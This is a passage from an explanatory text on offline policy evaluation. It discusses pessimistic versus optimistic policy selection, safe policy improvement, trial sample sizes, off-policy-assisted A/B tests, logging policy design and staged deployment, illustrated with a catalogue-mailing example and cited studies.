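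A version of the survival chain illustrates the problem. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the renewal probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging the subscriber's value over the possible probabilities gives 2 ln 2, or about $1.39. A Bellman equation that uses the average renewal probability of 0.5 gives only about $1.33, because it doesn't account for the fact that a subscriber with a high chance of renewing this month also has a high chance next month.

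Benyamine and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They consider criteria that depend only on the distribution of a policy's value across models and never fall when that value rises in every model. If the unknown model is fixed, the only such criteria that always satisfy Bellman equations are the worst case and the best case. The average also does if the model is redrawn at every step. Worst-case planning may therefore be popular as much for its convenience as for its merits. Other criteria can still be used, but they need approximations or an enlarged state.

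Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, propose one such approximation for large problems. They train a pool of neural models on the log and draw N of them. For each state and action, they keep the k models that predict the lowest future value, then average these predictions with more weight on the lower ones. Setting k to 1 gives robust planning, which they consider too conservative. Raising k makes the method less cautious, and raising N makes it more cautious.

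Lin and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, and on tasks with random transitions. This is evidence that moderate caution can produce good policies, but it doesn't test whether the computed value is a valid lower bound. The theoretical guarantee requires the drawn models to include the true one with high probability. Even if they always include it, the guarantee allows an average overestimate of up to λγ ln k/(1 − γ), where λ controls how evenly the method weights the k models.

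### Improving safely on the existing policy

A firm that already has a working policy may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best policy. Safe policy improvement means looking for the policy with the highest value among those that are, with high confidence, at least as good as the existing one.

A direct method is to put a lower bound on the difference between the two policies' values. Suppose the catalogue firm now mails only active customers. The estimated gain from mailing everyone is $5.35 per active customer, with a standard error of $6.90, so the 95 per cent lower bound on the gain is −$6.00 and the firm keeps its existing rule. If the estimates stayed the same, the firm would need about 45 records per row instead of ten to raise the bound to zero. The choice also depends on which rule the firm already uses. If it already mailed everyone, it would have no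 reason to stop based on the same log.

The pessimistic guarantee gives a related result, because the existing policy can serve as the comparison. Suppose each penalty is c/√N(s, a), and the log's n records are spread over m state-action pairs in proportion to the existing policy's occupancy. The new policy's value can then fall short of the existing one's by at most

2c √(m/n) / (1 − γ)

The largest occupancy ratio doesn't appear here because a log always covers the policy that produced it. This limits the possible harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement. A firm that wants that guarantee also has to check that the new policy's lower bound exceeds the existing policy's value.

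Other methods penalise any departure from the actions in the log. Buckman and colleagues analyse a version that subtracts αD(s)/(1 − γ)² at each step. Here α sets the degree of caution, and D(s) is the share of action probability that the new policy shifts away from the log's action frequencies in state s. At α = 1, the penalised value is a lower bound with high probability. But once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ = 0.99, the penalty for a complete change of action is at least the whole range of values, and the method imitates the log.

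This penalty also ignores the counts, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. If a log contains a few expert runs and many random ones, a method that stays close to the log's average behaviour will copy much of the random behaviour. Adding random runs doesn't increase a penalty based on counts, so the analyst can still follow the experts.

Bastani and colleagues designed a method for one-step decisions that also starts from the existing policy. It selects the policy with the highest expected z-score in a later significance test. This policy shifts action probabilities gradually and stops when some person would no longer have any chance of receiving one of the treatments. They give a formula for this highest z-score when there is one treatment and a control. If the score is too low, the firm knows in advance that its test data probably can't confirm any improvement.

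### What caution costs

Choosing a policy by its lower bound can mean rejecting a better one merely because the log has little data on it. Suppose we reverse the two-action example, so that the action with 999 records is worth 0 and the action with one record is worth 1. Choosing the higher average still gives the wrong action 16 per cent of the time, but choosing the higher lower bound does so 98 per cent of the time. The pessimistic guarantee remains true but is useless here, because it caps the loss at twice the better action's margin, which is 6.4, and no loss can exceed 1.

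An analyst who doesn't know which case applies can't rely on a worst-case argument to choose pessimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove a general version of this point for one-step decisions with finitely many actions. They consider rules that score each action by its average reward plus α/√N, where N is the number of records for that action. A negative α is pessimistic and a positive α is optimistic. For a wide range of α, including zero, the worst-case loss is at most on the order of 1/√N_min, where N_min is the smallest N for any action. No rule can reduce the worst-case loss below this by more than a logarithmic factor.

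This is compatible with the optimality results for pessimism because the two analyses cover different sets of problems. Chen and colleagues fix how well the log covers the best action, which limits how rare that action can be. Xiao and colleagues fix only the number of records for each action, so the best action may be the one with the fewest. In practice, the case for choosing a policy by a lower bound depends on whether the people who produced the log tended to choose good actions.

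Pessimism works well when the log has many records of at least one good action, and optimism works well when it has many records of every bad action, because choosing a high-scoring action with few records is then reasonable. The condition for pessimism is easier to meet when there are many actions. Xiao and colleagues compare their loss bounds when a random subset of actions has unlimited records and the others have one record each. If the subset contains five of ten actions, the loss bound is smaller for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6 per cent. If it contains one of two actions, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 50 per cent. In their simulations of actual losses, each approach did better in half the two-action problems, and pessimism did better in a rapidly growing share as the number of actions rose. The case for pessimism would be stronger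 if the behaviour policy favoured good actions.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is many times that of another reasonable rule, and that this ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. The ratio has little practical importance in the problems they construct, because both losses shrink exponentially and the difference between them becomes negligible.

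Pessimism does better than optimism or choosing the highest average under another criterion that they propose, which divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Pessimism's worst score is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible, while the other two rules' scores can be arbitrarily worse. But this criterion gives little weight to large losses when the best action has few records, which is where pessimism does badly, so it is the right measure only for someone willing to accept those losses.

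Caution does not protect against mistakes in the model's form either, because a lower bound is only as reliable as its standard error. In the earlier calculation with mailing records from only nine dates, the count-based standard error was about seven times too small. A nominal 95 per cent lower bound on the average outcome would be above the true value about 41 per cent of the time. Penalties and uncertainty sets based on N(s, a) have the same problem, because they also treat the records as independent. To make the margin wide enough, the analyst would have to know that the number of mailing dates, not the number of customers, limits how much information the log contains.

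## What can be settled offline, and what needs a real trial?

An offline estimate can settle the choice between two policies if the log covers the actions on which they differ, conditions haven't changed since, and the estimated difference is larger than any plausible error. Otherwise, the firm or hospital needs a trial, though the estimate can still help it decide which policies to test and how many people to include.

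Held-out records can't show whether conditions changed after a firm collected them. Timoshenko (2019), in *Machine learning methods for targeting and new product development*, reports two large field experiments on seven common methods for designing targeting policies, which decide what each customer receives. Model-driven methods did best when the training data were ideal, but their advantage vanished when the data had problems, such as when customers or their responses had changed. A firm that compared the methods only on old records could therefore choose one whose advantage has disappeared.

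### What an evaluation report should contain

Readers can judge an offline estimate only if they know how the analyst arrived at it. The last column of the table applies each item to the two-state catalogue example, in which the firm mails only active customers and the analyst recommends mailing everyone.

| Item | Reason to include it | Catalogue example |
|---|---|---|
| How the analyst chose the policy, and from how many candidates | The highest of many estimates tends to be too high | Highest value in the estimated model, out of four fixed rules |
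| Which records the analyst held out, and how often anyone used them | Choosing a policy on held-out data brings the optimism back | None held out |
| Estimated difference from the current policy, with an interval | The decision is whether to switch | $5.35 per active customer, 95% interval −$8.17 to $18.87 |
| Coverage of the policy's actions | An estimate from very few records can look certain | Ten records for each of the two rows the policy uses |
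| Results with other state summaries and horizons | The interval leaves out errors in the model's form | Mailing lapsed customers stops paying if γ is below about 0.48; no other states tried |

The interval includes both a large loss and a large gain, and the analyst used the same forty records to choose the policy and to estimate its value. The firm therefore has a reason to test the new rule but not to adopt it. With a larger log, the coverage entry should also give the number of separate dates or sites, since records from the same date aren't independent.

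### The size of a trial

Suppose a firm assigns subjects at random to two policies, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ = 10. Much of this spread may be internal variance, which a better model cannot remove. With n subjects under each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n).

The result is significant at the 5 per cent level if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

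n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Detecting a difference of 1 therefore takes about 1,570 subjects per arm, and detecting a difference of 0.5 takes four times as many.

It is safer to set δ to the smallest gain that would justify switching than to the offline estimate of the gain. After optimisation, that estimate is probably too high, which makes the trial too small. If the estimate is 2 and the true gain is 1, the formula gives only 393 subjects per arm. The trial then has a 29 per cent chance of detecting the real gain, and the firm may wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't work.

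For more complicated estimates, an analyst can simulate the whole experiment many times and count how often the result is significant, which estimates the power. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this before an experiment on customer discounts, with 100 repetitions for each setting. The experiment would reach 80 per cent power only if the effect on treated customers exceeded 20 per cent when a model chose whom to treat, or 30 per cent when the choice was random. With 100 repetitions, a power estimate of 80 per cent has a standard error of four percentage points, which is accurate enough for planning.

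The trial also has to last long enough for the outcome to appear. The mailing field trial ran for six months, and its researchers still had to use a model to estimate most of each customer's value.

### Narrowing the candidates

Offline estimates reduce the size of a trial most when there are many candidate policies. Suppose a firm wants to compare 20 policies with its existing one and keep the total chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 20 comparisons raises the number of subjects needed to about 2,990 per arm, or nearly 63,000 in all. If offline estimates cut the list to five, the trial needs about 2,340 per arm, or 14,000 in all.

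But the shortlist may leave out the best policy. Suppose one of the 20 policies is better than the rest by 1, the others are equally good, and the offline estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy then misses a shortlist of five about 39 per cent of the time, or about 11 per cent if the standard deviation is 0.5.

Dropping a candidate because of its offline estimate therefore doesn't show that it is worse. In their selection method, Ariq and Ahmad label a choice "global" only if comparisons based on real outcomes have ruled out every excluded candidate. Otherwise they label it "shortlist-conditional", which means that the winner may be the best only among the policies that reached the final comparison. A firm can check its screening by adding one or two rejected candidates, chosen at random, to the trial.

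How well the log covers a candidate policy's choices can show whether an offline ranking needs a live test. *Beyond IPS* estimates what share of each candidate's choices would rarely or never appear under the existing system. More data of the same kind won't remove the errors on those choices, so the paper uses this share to decide whether to trust the offline selection or test the candidates live. For example, if outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the log has no records for 3 per cent of a candidate's choices, its estimated value could be off by 0.03, so an offline lead of 0.02 would not be enough to show that it is better.

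### Testing only where the policies differ

An ordinary trial applies each policy to a separate group and compares the groups' average outcomes. A customer whom both policies would treat identically adds noise to this comparison but no information about the difference between the policies. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) gives the extreme case of a trial of two identical policies. The true difference is zero, but the estimated difference has the same variance as in a trial of two unrelated policies with equally variable outcomes.

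Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*, recommend that firms randomly assign customers to actions instead of policies, and that analysts set the difference between two policies' outcomes to zero for every customer for whom both recommend the same action. They illustrate this more precise comparison with data from a field experiment.

The gain depends mainly on how often the policies disagree. Suppose they recommend different actions for 20 per cent of customers, and outcomes vary as much among those customers as among the rest. An average difference of 1 over all customers is then a difference of 5 among that 20 per cent. Detecting it requires 63 such customers per arm, and finding them requires about 314 customers, a fifth of the original 1,570.

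Randomising the actions also lets the firm estimate the value of other targeting policies from the same experiment, including ones it designs later. However, some customers will receive an action that neither policy recommends. If there are many possible actions, few customers will receive the one a given policy would choose.

When decisions are repeated, the difference between two policies may not be zero even if they agree today. For example, two mailing rules may treat a customer alike now but differently once the customer lapses. Sakhi and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to a user's whole sequence of actions. Their method changes only the analysis of the trial, and it gives the ordinary difference in averages when the policies have nothing in common. It assumes that treating one user doesn't affect another, which could be false if both groups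 drew on the same limited stock.

When policies choose at random, they can agree partially. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, treats the trial as a log from a mixture of the two policies. If a share p of users gets policy π and the rest get μ, the probability of each action in the trial is π_b(a | s) = pπ(a | s) + (1 − p)μ(a | s). The estimated difference is

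(1/n) Σᵢ { [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) − μ(aᵢ | sᵢ)] / π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ) } (rᵢ − β)

where n is now the total number of users and β is a constant that reduces the variance. In an ordinary trial with an even split, every outcome has a weight of 2 or −2. If one policy shows an item with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, the new weight is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Jeunen proves that, with the best β, this estimate never has a higher variance than the ordinary one.

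An even split of traffic may no longer be best. In one of Jeunen's simulations, the existing policy chose a single safe action 95 per cent of the time, while the new one spread half its choices over 100 actions. Giving the new policy 81 per cent of the traffic cut the variance by about 18 per cent, because the trial then contained more records of the rarer actions. Jeunen's evidence is all from simulations, and the method requires the action probabilities of both policies, which can be hard to compute for large neural networks.

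### Sampling the disagreements directly

Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, go further and choose the probability of each action separately. They start from a baseline prediction of every outcome. If m(s, a) is the average squared error of that prediction, the lowest variance comes from

π_b(a | s) ∝ |π(a | s) − μ(a | s)| √m(s, a)

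The trial concentrates on actions where the policies differ and the outcome is hard to predict. Gupta and Maji fit the outcome prediction and the sampling rule to older data and fix both before the trial. If the prediction is poor, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased.

They simulated choices among 25, 50 or 75 actions, with a true difference of about half a percentage point in the success rate. Their best design needed 39 to 51 per cent as much traffic as an even-split test that already weighted outcomes by disagreement. The table gives results after 10,000 interactions, and the ranges cover six settings.

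| Test | Detects the difference | Picks the worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | 6–10% | 23–32% |
| Even split, weighted by disagreement | 15–20% | 15–23% |
| Sampling designed around disagreement | 21–38% | 5–14% |

Even the best design missed the difference more than 60 per cent of the time, so a small difference still needs a large trial.

The design could also be unpleasant for users. Suppose both policies show item A 90 per cent of the time, but one shows B 6 per cent and C 4 per cent of the time, while the other shows B 4 per cent and C 6 per cent. If all outcomes are equally hard to predict, the formula gives B and C half the traffic each and A none. Gupta and Maji reserve 5 per cent of traffic for uniformly random choices, which would raise A's share to less than 2 per cent. They leave to future work any limits on which actions a trial may sample, but a firm would probably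 need such limits before using the method.

### Making future logs more useful

A firm can also randomise its everyday decisions slightly and record the probabilities, so that it can later value policies that nobody has designed yet. It loses some value on the random choices. In the two-state catalogue example, suppose the firm mails everyone and its estimated model is right. An active customer is worth $30, but only $27.40 if the firm skips them once and then goes back to mailing everyone, so a thousand records of such skips would cost about $2,600.

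The firm has to randomise the kind of behaviour it may later want to evaluate. If it skips each customer with 5 per cent probability at each mailing date, only one customer in 8,000 will miss three given mailings in a row. To learn about long gaps, it would have to assign some customers to a planned series of skips, with starting dates spread over the year.

How to choose the probabilities depends on what the firm knows. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study one-step decisions with success-or-failure outcomes, valued by importance weighting. If the firm knows nothing about either the future policy or the success rates, choosing every action equally often gives the smallest worst-case error. If it knows only the policy, it should run that policy. If it knows both, the best probabilities are

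π_b(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) √r(s, a)

For example, suppose two actions succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and the target policy takes the better one only 10 per cent of the time. The best logging policy takes it 25 per cent of the time. The resulting estimate has about 24 per cent less variance than one from running the target policy, and the success rate during logging is 30 per cent instead of 18. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy never gives a less precise estimate or a lower success rate than the target policy. The result assumes known success rates, but a firm that knew them exactly would not need to evaluate the policy.

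In practice the firm's predictions are noisy, and treating them as exact makes the later estimate less precise. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling the predictions towards their average before using them to design the log. In their simulations, this could produce more accurate estimates than running the target policy.

If the firm has several candidate policies, it should replace π(a | s) with the square root of the average of π(a | s)² over the candidates. Suppose four of five deterministic candidates would choose one action and the fifth would choose another. If the two actions have equal success rates, the first should appear in the log twice as often as the second, not four times as often.

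When there are many actions, uniform randomisation produces poor recommendations and wastes records. Douglas and colleagues simulated 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the best ten. A log restricted to the ten items with the highest noisy predictions gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as a uniform log did from 100,000. On average, a uniform log of 1,000 records contains only one record of an item the target policy might choose.

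But the restricted log can't give an unbiased estimate for a later policy that uses any of the other 9,990 items. When the firm doesn't know which policies it will evaluate, Douglas and colleagues advise moderately favoring promising actions instead of always taking the one that looks best.

### Screening robot policies in a learned simulator

Physical robot tests are slow, and each run gives only a success or a failure. By the same sample-size calculation, distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent takes about 385 runs per policy. Researchers therefore use learned video models to screen policies first. The model takes the current camera image and the robot's next action and generates the next image. The policy chooses its next action based on that image, and the process repeats until the task ends.

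According to Ariq and Ahmad, studies of such systems, including WorldEval and WorldGym, found meaningful correlations between simulated and physical performance, and some policy rankings carried over to real robots. Ariq and Ahmad object that these studies mostly report overall correlations or average ranking errors, not how good the top-ranked policy is.

In the newer PrimeSim test, the better video model's estimates came close to the reference success rates. But those rates came from a conventional simulator, so the test couldn't detect errors that both simulators share. Since the weaker video model underrated the best policies most, a laboratory should physically test several highly ranked policies, not just the top one, and a few low-ranked ones to check whether the simulator ranks good policies too low.

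### Staged deployment

A firm can limit the harm from a bad policy by trying it on a small random group first and enlarging the group in stages. Early stages reveal common failures but can miss rare ones, just as the factory's log missed the machine breakdowns. If none of the 300 people in a first stage has a serious accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

The firm may also be tempted to test at each new stage whether the policy is already better. Testing at the 5 per cent level on five equally spaced occasions raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 per cent, so the firm should either wait for the planned sample or use a stricter threshold. It should also compare the two policies within each stage. If a shop expands the new policy just before Christmas and then averages over all stages, seasonal sales will look like an effect of the policy.

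Once the firm has real outcomes, it can compare them with the prediction, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Suppose the offline estimate of the gain was 2 with a standard error of 1, and a trial with 1,570 subjects per arm finds a gain of 1 with a standard error of 0.36. The shortfall of 1 then has a standard error of 1.06, so it could easily be due to chance.

Comparing single steps is often more informative, and the results arrive much sooner. By the simulation identity, the error in a policy's value comes from errors in one-step predictions, which the firm can check in the states that the new policy reaches. The two-state catalogue model predicts that 30 per cent of mailed lapsed customers will be active at the next mailing date. If only 200 of the first 1,000 return, the firm knows within one mailing period that the prediction is too high, years before it could measure the customers'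 full value. It can then correct the estimate and recalculate whether the mailings pay.

Comparing each group's result with its prediction helps to locate an error. If the old and new policies both fall short of their predictions by a similar amount, conditions have probably changed since the firm collected the log. If only the new policy falls short, the more likely cause is a poor estimate for the actions it takes or the states it reaches more often than the old one. By recording the prediction and the result for every policy it tests, the firm can also learn how much its offline estimates usually overstate the gain, and reduce its next estimate accordingly.

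A trial's result can also go out of date. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* compared the effect of the same discount, $4.99 for eight weeks, in two experiments. The confidence intervals overlapped in most months, but the estimates for the first and sixth months were quite different. If it is ethical, a firm can keep a small random group on the old policy after full deployment to check whether the new one is still better.
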